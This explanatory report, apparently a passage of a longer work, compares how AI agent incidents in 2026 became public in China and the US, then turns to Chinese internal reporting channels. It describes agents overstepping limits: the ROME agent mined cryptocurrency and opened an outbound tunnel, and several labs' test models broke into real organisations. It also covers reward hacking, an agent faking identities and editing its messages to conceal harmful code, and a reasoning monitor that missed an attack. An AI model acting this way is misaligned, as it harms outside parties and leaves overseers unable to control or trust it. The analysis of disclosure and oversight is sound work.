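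The paper introduced ROME, an open-source programming agent, and the tools for training it. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) describes it as a fairly small model with 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. The team trained it partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempted programming tasks in a sandbox, a software environment meant to be sealed off from everything else, and automatic tests checked whether the finished code worked. Training made the agent more likely to repeat the steps that led to success. This kind of scoring does not discourage an agent from doing unrelated things during a task unless someone adds a penalty for them.

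### How the team found out

The team got its first warning early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations on its training servers. The violations included attempts to reach parts of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The training curves, which researchers use to track a model's progress, had shown no sign of trouble.

The researchers first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured rule for outgoing traffic or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team compared the times of the firewall alerts with its own system records and the logs of the agent's actions. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred while the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed the agent starting the steps that produced it. In the instance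 the team found most striking, the agent opened a remote-access channel from Alibaba's cloud to an outside computer. Because the connection started from the inside, defences against incoming traffic were of little use.

The first alert came from the firewall, so nobody had to decide whether to complain about a colleague's project. Diagnosing the problem still required people with access to both sets of records and the patience to compare them. If the violations had occurred only once, the team might well have blamed a configuration error. The alert was also triggered by unusual network traffic, so an agent that misbehaved entirely within its sandbox would probably not have set it off.

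### What the team changed

The researchers reviewed the logs of their whole dataset and sorted the problems into three groups. The first was harmful actions, spontaneous or provoked by malicious input. The second was breaches of limits that people had set, such as taking an irreversible step without permission. The third was untrustworthy conduct, including hidden side objectives and tampering with logs, though they gave no example of an agent doing either.

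The team then built a system that planted traps in otherwise harmless tasks. For example, an agent asked to edit code might be nudged towards changing protected system files because that was the quickest way to finish. For each trap, the team produced an example of an agent completing the task safely and used these examples in later training.

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) adds that the researchers placed tighter restrictions on the model, and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) that ROME "was stopped". The researchers' own account mentions neither and describes only the new training data. The difference matters because a working restriction stops an agent from opening a connection even if training has failed to make it less inclined to. It is also hard to tell whether the training worked, because the team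 evaluated ROME on tool use, general tasks and command-line work, and none of these tests measured safety.

### Doubts about the explanation

The researchers describe the behaviours as "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization" (RL is reinforcement learning). "Instrumental" is ambiguous here. AI safety researchers use it for things an agent pursues as a means to something else, and they have long argued that agents with very different goals would all find money and computing power useful. The Block reads the sentence this way, writing that the agent apparently decided more resources would help it complete its tasks.

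The evidence for that reading is weak. A side effect is not normally a means to anything, and the researchers quoted no reasoning from the agent about what the money was for. They also wrote that the tasks did not require the behaviour, and it is hard to see how cryptocurrency could help a program pass its tests. Training may instead have rewarded adventurous use of tools, because some of it led to success, and the mining may have been a useless by-product. A better sandbox might be enough to deal with such an agent. An agent that sought resources for a purpose would be more worrying, since it might look for another way to get them and have a reason to hide what it was doing.

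The agent may not have been ROME. The paper describes the incident in its section on data preparation and refers only to "the agent". To produce training examples, the team also had stronger models attempt tasks, including a much larger Alibaba model and Anthropic's Claude, so one of those could have been responsible. The researchers' references to reinforcement learning logs make it more likely that the agent was a model in training, which is how the press understood it.

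Some readers suspected that a person was responsible, either an employee mining cryptocurrency on the side or an outsider who had planted instructions in material that the agent read. The second explanation is plausible because the team drew on more than 20,000 public code repositories for its tasks and probably could not have checked them all by hand. Criminals also spread mining software through AI tools. *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) reports that CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response team, warned about malicious add-ons for AI systems that trick users into running mining software.

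The team's comparison of alerts and logs is strong evidence against the possibility that an employee or intruder was simply running a mining program on the same servers, because that traffic would not be expected to coincide with the agent's actions. It is weaker evidence against planted instructions, because an agent that obeyed them would have started the same steps itself and left much the same log. The researchers ruled out task prompts that asked for mining, but they did not describe checking everything else the agent had read.

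Outsiders cannot verify the account because the researchers reproduced none of the logs. They mentioned a statistical analysis of the incidents but did not report how many episodes there were, how much computing power the agent diverted or whether it earned anything. An AI-text detector classed the passage as machine-written, but this is weak evidence of fabrication, since such detectors are unreliable and a team can use a language model to write up a real event. Outright invention seems unlikely, because a team that had made up a sensational story would presumably have put it in the abstract, and this one left it out.

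### From page 15 to the headlines

The account of the incident begins on the paper's fifteenth page, after detailed descriptions of the training data. The Block dates the first version of the paper to December and a revision to January, but does not specify which first included the passage. Either way, the passage had been public for more than a month before many people noticed it. In early March 2026 Alexander Long, who runs the AI research firm Pluralis, drew attention to it on X, calling it an "insane sequence of statements buried in an Alibaba tech ...". Axios, The Block and Semafor covered it between 7 and 9 March.

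There is no sign that anyone tried to suppress the passage in the meantime. It was a few paragraphs on safety in a paper about something else, and most specialists who opened it were probably looking for the training method or the test scores. The early complaint about Microsoft's Sydney chatbot went unnoticed in a similar way.

Incident databases also depended on the press. The OECD's entry, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), is dated 7 March, more than two months after the paper first appeared. Its automated explanation of why the case qualifies as an incident or hazard opens with an unrelated wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot. Axios had mentioned such a lawsuit in its article covering ROME.

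Alibaba and the researchers did not immediately reply to questions from Axios or The Block. Neither outlet mentioned a response from a Chinese regulator, so it is unclear whether officials in Beijing heard about the incident before foreign journalists did, or whether they considered it important. It is also unclear how much the Chinese public learned, since the paper was written in English for specialists. CNCERT's June warning shows that a Chinese agency will openly discuss AI and illicit mining when criminals are to blame, but misconduct by a leading company's own model would be a more delicate subject.

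### How much one disclosure proves

The case is good evidence that Chinese teams can publish failures of this kind. The researchers named their employer's cloud service, acknowledged "clear legal and reputational exposure" and called current models "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability". They also asked other researchers to study the problem. Their account of how they traced the fault omits the numbers, but it is more informative than anything Tencent published about Yuanbao's insults.

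However, this failure was fairly easy to admit. It had no political content, and the only harm the team reported was to Alibaba, whose processors the agent used for mining. The team could present a remedy along with the problem. The story was also slightly flattering, because an agent that gets out of its sandbox is evidently capable, and the researchers wrote that they were impressed.

ROME was also a research model, not one of Alibaba's main products. On six sets of coding and command-line tasks, it averaged 37.6%, against 43.4% for Qwen3-Coder-Plus, one of the company's proprietary models. A company has much more to lose from a similar report about a model it sells to banks or government offices, and its lawyers would probably want to see the draft. The ROME case doesn't show whether they would approve its publication.

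Like the chatbot cases, this one cannot show how many other failures stayed private. Finding that out would require an independent count of incidents, for example from the firewall records of several Chinese cloud companies, but those records are not public.

Less dramatic admissions may be more common, because they help other engineers. The ROME team also warned that flawed tests can teach an agent to exploit weaknesses in the grading instead of solving the task, a problem known as reward hacking. It reported that a noticeable share of the expert solutions it had collected for training passed their tests despite having errors. Developers everywhere have this problem, so a team risks little embarrassment by describing it, even though a model that learns to satisfy the grader is a modest example of misaligned AI.

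### Tencent's agents on Alibaba's map

A second Chinese case became public in October 2026 by a different route. *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior* (Amir, 2026) reports that AI agents being tested at Tencent made more than 2,600 attempts in 11 days to get past the defences of Alibaba's map service while trying to find out which gate visitors to a zoo use. Researchers traced the activity to Tencent's cloud servers and hid a message for the agents on a web page, and the agents replied.

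Tencent acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior", but who was responsible for the agents is less clear. Amir says Tencent was testing them. Udinmwen (2026), in *Invisible website text made a rogue AI fleet on Tencent Cloud reach*, reports that the company blamed third-party testing and the episode raised questions about who controlled the agents. Tencent had also pointed to third parties in 2017, when it withdrew BabyQ and XiaoBing.

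Tencent's admission is therefore weaker evidence of openness than Alibaba's paper, because outsiders had already traced the agents to Tencent's servers. The case does show that a Chinese company can't always hide a failure by staying silent. Agents that act on the open internet leave traces on other people's systems, as American companies also discovered in 2026, and those systems may belong to a rival with no reason to keep quiet. Outsiders would have had no traffic to trace if the agents had been looking for the zoo gate on one of Tencent's own maps.

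## AI agents that broke into outside systems: what American companies disclosed in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that AI models it was testing had broken into another company's computer systems. Anthropic, Meta and Google made similar admissions by the end of September. All four companies had been testing how well their models could hack. In a typical test, a model has to break into a mock target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, but some models broke into real organisations instead. These failures resemble the ones at Alibaba and Tencent, but they happened in a country with a free press and independent courts, so they are a fair test of how well an open society exposes such failures.

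Until the middle of July, openness had made no difference to what the public knew. Anthropic's Claude models had entered outside systems in January and again from April, and Google's Gemini models had done so in May. None of this was public, and Anthropic did not know about its own cases. The lack of reports was not evidence of safety, because a free press cannot report incidents that nobody has noticed.

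### The victim published first

Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intruder on its servers around the weekend of 11 July. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and on 16 July it published a notice blaming an autonomous AI agent, though it did not know whose. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

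Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had confirmed its role to Hugging Face only that week. OpenAI's version, as given in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, is more favorable to the company. In that version, OpenAI's security team discovered the odd activity, Hugging Face's team detected and stopped it on its side, and the two teams then got in touch. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI may have noticed something wrong well before it knew whose servers the models had reached. OpenAI might have gone public without prompting, but keeping quiet would have been risky once Hugging Face had described the attack and called in the authorities.

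OpenAI's first account was short, and Fortune (2026) described heavy pressure from security researchers and executives to publish more. The company released a technical report on 26 August. OpenAI had missed several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to agents using an improvised message board, but the people on call let the test continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. As with Microsoft's Sydney chatbot, people had noticed and reported the problem, but nobody acted in time. OpenAI also acknowledged in the report that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their surroundings, so other developers can check their own training for the same problem.

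### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

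Irregular, a contractor, had built the tests. Anthropic told the models they had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left one open. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and got into a database of customer or business records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it in the hour or so before the repository's defences removed it.

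The July search missed a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for an upcoming investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records, and a Claude model read the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The wider search found no other case as serious.

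*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published on 9 September, also withdrew much of the company's July explanation. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models wrote in their reasoning that they thought they were in a simulation. Its researchers later re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, after editing the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

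The re-runs also weakened a second reassurance from July. Anthropic had said that its newest model stopped by itself when it realised its target was real, but in most of the re-runs that model kept attacking. A reader who saw only the July post would have been misled about whether the models had misbehaved or had merely been misinformed, which is the distinction that matters for misaligned AI. Anthropic attributes the error partly to its wish to publish quickly. Trading some accuracy for speed seems reasonable if a company later corrects its errors, as Anthropic did.

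In the September post, Anthropic also disclosed a weakness in its monitoring that no victim or journalist could have uncovered. The company tested several of its monitoring systems on the records of the incidents. One kind, which reviews a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor accepted, as the model had, that the activity was part of a simulation. A manager who relied on that monitor would have received a false report that all was well, even though nothing in it was meant to deceive.

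### Brief confirmations from Meta and Google

Meta's case seems to have reached the public through the press. The Information's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* ran as an exclusive, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident to other outlets on 5 August. According to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, the spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which also tested Meta's models. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) compared the case to Anthropic's because the connection was open by mistake in both, whereas an OpenAI agent had exploited an unknown flaw to get out.

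Meta did not name the company that its model had entered. Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. Meta did not make clear to reporters who noticed the intrusion or how long Meta had known about it. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta promised a full retrospective after its investigation.

Google took longer, confirming in September that Gemini models had broken into three companies in May, again during a test run by Irregular (Willison, 2026). Anthropic had told Irregular about the open connection on 27 July, so Google could in principle have started checking its own records around then, but it is unclear when it did. Sharing a contractor made the failure more widespread, but it also meant that one company's discovery was a strong hint that the others might have the same problem.

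### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 9 October Anthropic published a second batch of cases, which it considered much less severe. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites and bypassing restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, wrote that the company found these cases in a review that began in July. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

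The case that drew the most attention was a small one involving a false tip to police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model instructed to invent and carry out sample tasks on random web pages, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders. It indicated that it might have information about one of them. The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026).

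The police knew nothing about the incident until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it happened. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself took more than two months to find out, so most of the delay probably came before the company knew. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police were angry nonetheless.

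Anthropic's report named none of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Before the report was published, the Philadelphia police chose to identify themselves in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | How it became public | Time from event to publication |
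|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | About 11 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI also saw unusual activity | Victim on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | About 5 days |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | Anthropic, in a review | Anthropic on 30 July | Up to 4 months |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | Anthropic, while gathering files for METR | Anthropic on 9 September | 7 to 8 months |
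| British government test | 25 to 28 July | The testers | The testers on 4 August | 7 to 10 days |
| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | Press and Meta, early August | Unknown |
| Google | May | Not stated | Google's confirmation in September | About 4 months |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | Anthropic | Police and Anthropic on 9 October | 12 weeks |

Where the discovery dates are known, most of the delay between incident and disclosure came from slow detection. Anthropic published its first three incidents six days after finding them, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two fastest disclosures came from organisations whose own security teams detected the activity within days.

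### What outside bodies added

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, ran the British test in the table. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff stopped the tests within about an hour and then reviewed all 122 runs. In ten of them, agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

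Outsiders would have had a milder impression of Mythos 5 if Anthropic had been the only source. Anthropic wrote that Claude never tried to hide what it had done in the company's own four incidents. In the British test, however, an agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project. When somebody challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier messages to look innocent. The volunteer refused the code. Such conduct may be rare under other conditions, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and some of the tasks contained errors that made them look unsolvable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report.

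In October 2026, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It placed less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR believed that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR was also not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

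Public officials, unlike testers, can demand documents, and a subpoena is harder to refuse than a researcher's request. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve its records, according to Axios. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts that a Democrat and a Republican in Congress cited the breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. None of these steps had yet revealed anything new to the public about the models.

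Employees warned about models that outsiders could not test. Axios reported on 24 November that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Employees' fears are weaker evidence than a published test, and staff at these companies may worry more than most people, but outsiders can hardly get this kind of news from anyone else.

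### What stayed secret

Most of this outside scrutiny depended on the companies' permission. Anthropic gave METR wide access for its investigation of the four incidents, including access to employees, who could share confidential information. The agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed. AISI could switch off the developers' filters because the developers treated it as a trusted partner. A company that disliked a tester's conclusions could presumably give it less access the next time, so testers have some reason to be tactful. METR's October review was blunt, so the effect cannot have been overwhelming.

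Publication is also partial. Anthropic released a lightly redacted record of the Mythos 5 incident where other researchers could see it, but held back the others to protect the organisations affected. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* assessed how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The company may have been sincerely concerned about safety, but it could have given the same reason to guard its trade secrets, and a reader of the redacted version cannot tell which motive counted for more.

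The federal government has also been reluctant to share information. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their release, but the announcement later disappeared from its website, Fortune (2026) reported. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. If federal testers saw an agent do what AISI's testers saw, the public might not hear of it. Democracies also have closed channels. Anthropic briefed the White House on the October cases that involved government agencies, and the public version left out details that could have identified the agencies.

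Government action can also make companies nervous. In June the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take its newest models offline, one of them for 18 days, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The White House objected that an entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had gained access to a model, so the controls were not a punishment for admitting a failure. But a company that has just lost its best products this way may be more cautious about what it tells officials. Anthropic still disclosed its first three incidents in July.

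### Political openness and company policy

Much of what Anthropic did requires no political freedom. Any company can keep records of its tests, search them after a rival's accident and tell the victims what it finds. Alibaba's researchers similarly used their logs to trace the ROME agent's misconduct. Apart from a few state laws on incident reports and whistleblowers, little in American law seems to have required Anthropic to search 481 million records. If Anthropic had not disclosed its first three incidents, they would probably have stayed hidden, because the victims it first reached had noticed nothing and reporters would have had no leads.

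Openness better explains the disclosures that companies did not control. Hugging Face could announce an attack by an unknown AI developer without clearing the text with a propaganda office. A city police department could publicly rebuke a leading American AI company, and a state official could investigate another without asking the president. Employees who talk to reporters risk their jobs, but the reporters can print what they hear. The same freedom probably explains why Meta commented at all in early August, before it had finished its investigation.

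AISI is a state testing body, and such bodies also exist outside democracies, including in China. AISI stands out because it published its own mistakes within a week. It disclosed that it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran and that it had been slow to reconsider giving the agents internet access. An agency in any country could adopt a policy of publishing its mistakes, but the policy is easier to keep up where ministers expect the press to find out eventually.

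Openness also helped shape company policy in this case. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had published, and OpenAI published after Hugging Face had. Chinese developers and officials could read the same reports, and a laboratory in Hangzhou could have searched its own records that week as easily as one in San Francisco. But if it had found a break-in, it would have had less reason to expect a victim or journalist to publish first.

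## Internal reference reports and what local officials leave out

Internal reference reports (neican) are restricted bulletins in which Chinese journalists and researchers tell leaders what newspapers may not print. They are one of the closed channels through which China's rulers could learn of a dangerous AI system. A journalist who learned of an AI break-in, for example, might be unable to publish the story but could still report it to officials.

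### Who writes the reports and who reads them

The same people often write for both the public and officials. The political scientist Martin Dimitrov explains in *Eyes Only* that editors at Xinhua, the state news agency, and at the major newspapers and publishing houses decide whether a piece goes to the public or only to officials. Universities and think tanks also send in reports. Chinese academics told Dimitrov that these can earn them bigger bonuses and faster promotion than articles in open journals. Kang's *In Xi's China, even internal reports fall prey to censorship* reports that most outlets supply local and provincial officials, and only a few, such as Xinhua and the People's Daily, write directly for the national leadership.

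Officials' access to internal reports depends on their rank. The reports are classified as internal, confidential, secret or top secret, and fewer people may read them at each higher level. Xinhua's most sensitive bulletin goes to the Politburo Standing Committee, the handful of people at the top of the Communist Party. A second tier goes to ministers and provincial leaders, and a third goes to prefectures, the level between province and county. County officials get a weekly selection of milder items.

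The reports cover corruption, strikes, industrial accidents and public criticism, which would be ordinary news in many countries. Dimitrov coded 3,612 issues of the bulletin *Internal Reference* from 1949 to 1964 and found famine, shortages, ethnic unrest and hostile remarks about the Party, while the People's Daily printed praise. A leaked 2011 guide told writers to be objective and clear, and listed disasters, epidemics and "unexpected incidents" as subjects that public media could cover only with a senior leader's approval. A serious AI accident would presumably count as an unexpected incident.

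A leader can ignore a report, read it, or write instructions on it, known as pishi. Under the bureaucracy's internal rules, a report that receives pishi automatically becomes a policy document. Central leaders wrote instructions on 1,460 Xinhua reports in 2005 and on 4,557 in 2011. The increase is good evidence against the cliché that communist leaders ignore their informants. But it is a poor measure of how much bad news they receive, because the count excludes reports that subordinates decided not to write.

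### What people volunteer and what the state extracts

In *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), which compares China with communist Bulgaria, Dimitrov argues that communist regimes can learn through the Party, the secret police and internal journalism what their people think. Elections, protests and a freer press would also reveal discontent, but they would reveal it to the public too, which would help opponents organise. His view differs from most theories of dictatorship, which hold that rulers cannot overcome their ignorance.

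Dimitrov's view conflicts with that of Lorentzen, who thinks the regime permits some investigative reporting because it needs the information. In July 2024 the Beijing News revealed that tankers were carrying fuel and then cooking oil without being washed in between. Dimitrov suspects that leaders had read about the practice months or years earlier and allowed the story so that the government could appear responsive. He admits that only the internal reports, which remain secret, could confirm this. If he is right, a newspaper story about a faulty AI product might mean that officials had known about the fault for some time.

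Dimitrov also distinguishes information that people volunteer from information that the state extracts. Extracted information is harder to interpret because people who suspect surveillance may pretend to be loyal, whereas someone who petitions for unpaid wages has no reason to lie about wanting them. Bulgaria's secret police produced a report on people's dreams, and officials did not know what to do with it. Dimitrov told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that camera footage is also hard to interpret, which is why China still relies on human informants to work out what people intend.

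Dimitrov chose to compare China with Bulgaria partly because Bulgaria's regime had run its full course and its archives are open. He told Marquis (2023), in *Martin Dimitrov on ‘Dictatorship and Information’*, that both countries were also unitary states without Soviet troops, had sizeable ethnic minorities and became less repressive over time. Kuran emphasised the surprise of 1989, but Dimitrov found in the Bulgarian archives that the rulers knew in extraordinary detail how unpopular they were. Both accounts may be partly right, because rulers can know that they are unpopular without knowing when they will fall. The economy was also too weak for Bulgaria's rulers to buy support, and people had lost much of their fear. Similarly, a ruler could learn of an AI failure but have no means of correcting it.

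### One prefecture's leaked emails

Dimitrov's archives mostly contain what officials chose to write down for their superiors. In *Concealing Corruption*, Pan and Chen (2018) measured what officials left out, using emails leaked from the propaganda department of a prefecture in south-central China that they call J. Prefecture. Such departments monitor online complaints and report them to the propaganda department one level up. These reports have less standing than Xinhua's bulletins, but they also inform leaders in private. The department has an obvious conflict of interest, because the prefecture's own leaders decide whether its head gets promoted.

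The archive contained 2,768 emails from May 2012 to December 2014. Pan and Chen concentrated on January to November 2014, when the archive was fullest. In those months the department's monitoring reports listed 1,412 complaints, not counting exact duplicates. The department kept some reports inside the prefecture and sent others to the province, asking provincial leaders in the subject line to inspect them. Pan and Chen could therefore compare what the department knew with what it passed on.

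The researchers read each complaint and recorded whether it accused the prefecture or one of its counties of wrongdoing, meaning corruption, violence or another breach of the law. They also looked up the careers of the 14 members of the prefecture's top Party committee. They counted a county as tied to the leadership if at least two members had been born or had worked there, and six of the twelve counties met this test.

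| Complaint | Listed by the department | Sent to the province | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Wrongdoing in a county with ties | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Wrongdoing in a county without ties | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| All complaints | 1,412 | 590 | 42% |

Pan and Chen print the first share as 31%, but 17 out of 78 is 22%. Their statistical model agrees with the lower figure. If p is the probability that the department sends a complaint to the province, the version of the model without further controls is

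log[p / (1 − p)] = −0.282 − 0.997P + 0.289C − 0.012T − 0.482(C × T).

A complaint that accuses nobody has a 43% chance of being reported to higher officials, whether or not the county has ties. A complaint that accuses a county has a 50% chance if the county has no ties and a 38% chance if it does. Ties therefore seem to matter only when there is wrongdoing to hide.

The evidence that the prefecture protected itself is strong, but the evidence that it protected its friends is weaker. With the researchers' controls added, a gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time even if ties made no difference. The controls covered other reasons for holding a complaint back, such as that it was unimportant, rested on hearsay or was not the province's business, but none of them explained the pattern. Two of the controls suggest further distortion. The prefecture was 46 percentage points less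 likely to forward complaints that affected many people than those that affected a single person or household, and 51 points more likely to forward the most positively worded complaints than the most negative.

The department concealed bad news mainly by leaving it out of its reports. It reported that police in one county had tortured suspects, but not that city guards in another had beaten citizens outside a conference on petitions and social stability. It could delete posts only on websites that the prefecture ran, and 84% of the complaints were on other sites. Provincial officials could have found many of the omitted complaints with a search engine. A department that sends regular and truthful reports has met its formal duty, so superiors find it harder to punish omissions than forged statistics.

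The emails cannot show what provincial leaders knew, since they might have heard about the missing complaints by telephone or over dinner. Pan and Chen reply that other channels make omission riskier, so finding it anyway is stronger evidence that it was deliberate. That is a good argument about the department's motives, but it doesn't prove that provincial leaders were unaware of the complaints, because they may have known and not cared. The researchers also could not check whether the accusations were true, or count complaints that the department never listed. The study covered only one prefecture, although its leaders' career incentives were common. In 45 of 54 prefectures that the researchers sampled elsewhere, local and provincial leaders stood in the same position on the career ladder.

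### Competing channels and other remedies

Beijing knows that officials leave information out as reports move up the hierarchy, and it has added channels that bypass them. Citizens can petition in person, call hotlines or report corruption through an app. Central officials make surprise visits and monitor social media. Prefectural officials who hide a complaint must therefore worry that their superiors will hear of it from someone else.

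A prefecture's petition offices and police, however, answer mainly to the same leaders as its propaganda department, so they resemble the two channels in the worked example that both led to the same minister. Pan and Chen found no clear evidence that the department was more willing to report matters that had also led to petitions or protests. State security should be harder for local leaders to control, because its offices answer mainly to higher state security offices.

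An experiment gives some evidence that officials fear exposure. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, posted requests online to 2,103 Chinese counties, and about a third responded. Counties were more responsive when the writer threatened to tell higher levels of government, which suggests that county officials thought their superiors might listen. But the threat led officials to reply to the citizen, and an official who settles a case quietly also removes a reason for the news to travel upward.

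Petitions have a different weakness because citizens may stop submitting them when they lose trust. Dimitrov told Marquis that the petition rate keeps falling, even though citizens in most provinces now submit more than half of their petitions online, which should have increased the number. He blames officials' failure to respond. Complaints also declined in Eastern Europe as the regimes approached collapse. Insiders there recognised that people had lost trust, but a less perceptive government could mistake the decline for contentment.

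Monitoring social media catches some misconduct. Pan and Chen cite research finding that Weibo posts naming officials in connection with corruption predicted later charges against them. But when they wrote, the central government was still building its national monitoring system and planned to extend it only down to prefectures. Pan and Chen also mention surprise visits but don't test whether they work. Party discipline inspectors can punish a department for poor monitoring, but they first have to notice what is missing.

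Xinhua's reporters can bypass local government, and their internal reports have brought down officials. Local officials know this and have threatened or bribed reporters. Kang describes how officials in Shanxi province gave reporters cash and gold ingots to cover up a mine accident that killed 38 people.

### Frankness under Xi Jinping

Xi understood the power of these reports early. When he governed Fujian province, he socialised with reporters from Xinhua and the People's Daily, a former journalist told Kang. A dozen academics, businesspeople and state journalists told Kang that the reports have become less frank since Xi took power in 2012. One Xinhua reporter, whose work had helped bring down a senior executive at a state company, can no longer publish such disclosures because the agency will not protect him.

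Kang's clearest example comes from the war in Ukraine. A Chinese expert suggested in an internal report that the foreign minister call his Ukrainian counterpart, and the call took place about a week later. A colleague then proposed recommending a call between Xi and President Zelenskyy, but the expert reportedly answered, "If I do that, I won't be able to write another report again." Another scholar, Hu Wei, criticised the war in a public essay because he feared that his superiors would block an internal one. Censors blocked the essay within hours, but more than 100,000 people had already viewed it.

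Internal reports also draw increasingly on the internet, and some bulletins consist largely of social media posts. Because their own censors have already removed criticism online, leaders who read these bulletins may mistake its absence for public agreement.

Dimitrov says the reports still bring the leadership bad news under Xi, and that leaders have paid more attention to them since 2011. But his exact figures for written comments end that year, before Xi took power, so they can't show whether writers have since become more timid. Kang's evidence is more recent, but it comes largely from anonymous interviews, and apart from the early Wuhan outbreak his main examples concern foreign policy. Both accounts could be right if the system remains busy but writers have learned to avoid subjects on which Xi has committed himself. Reports on local subjects Kang mentions, such as air pollution or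 spoiled pickles, carry much less risk.

### What an AI failure would meet

Neither Dimitrov nor Pan and Chen studied an AI failure, so how officials would treat one has to be inferred. Suppose that a city has bought an AI system to sort emergency calls, its mayor has won praise for it, and the system begins sending ambulances to the wrong addresses. The mayor's subordinates have the same motive to leave this out of their reports as J. Prefecture had to omit accusations against itself. If a neighbouring city bought the same system from a company with no local connections, its officials could readily report the fault and blame the supplier. Beijing would therefore probably learn of a fault in a widely sold product, but one in a single prestigious project could stay hidden much longer.

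Much of this reporting system is also designed to detect public anger. Complaints from angry callers would soon appear in a propaganda department's list, even if the department did not pass the list on. A model that misbehaves without annoying anyone would produce no complaints, so leaders would have to hear about it from a company, perhaps under a formal duty to report, or from an expert who understood the problem.

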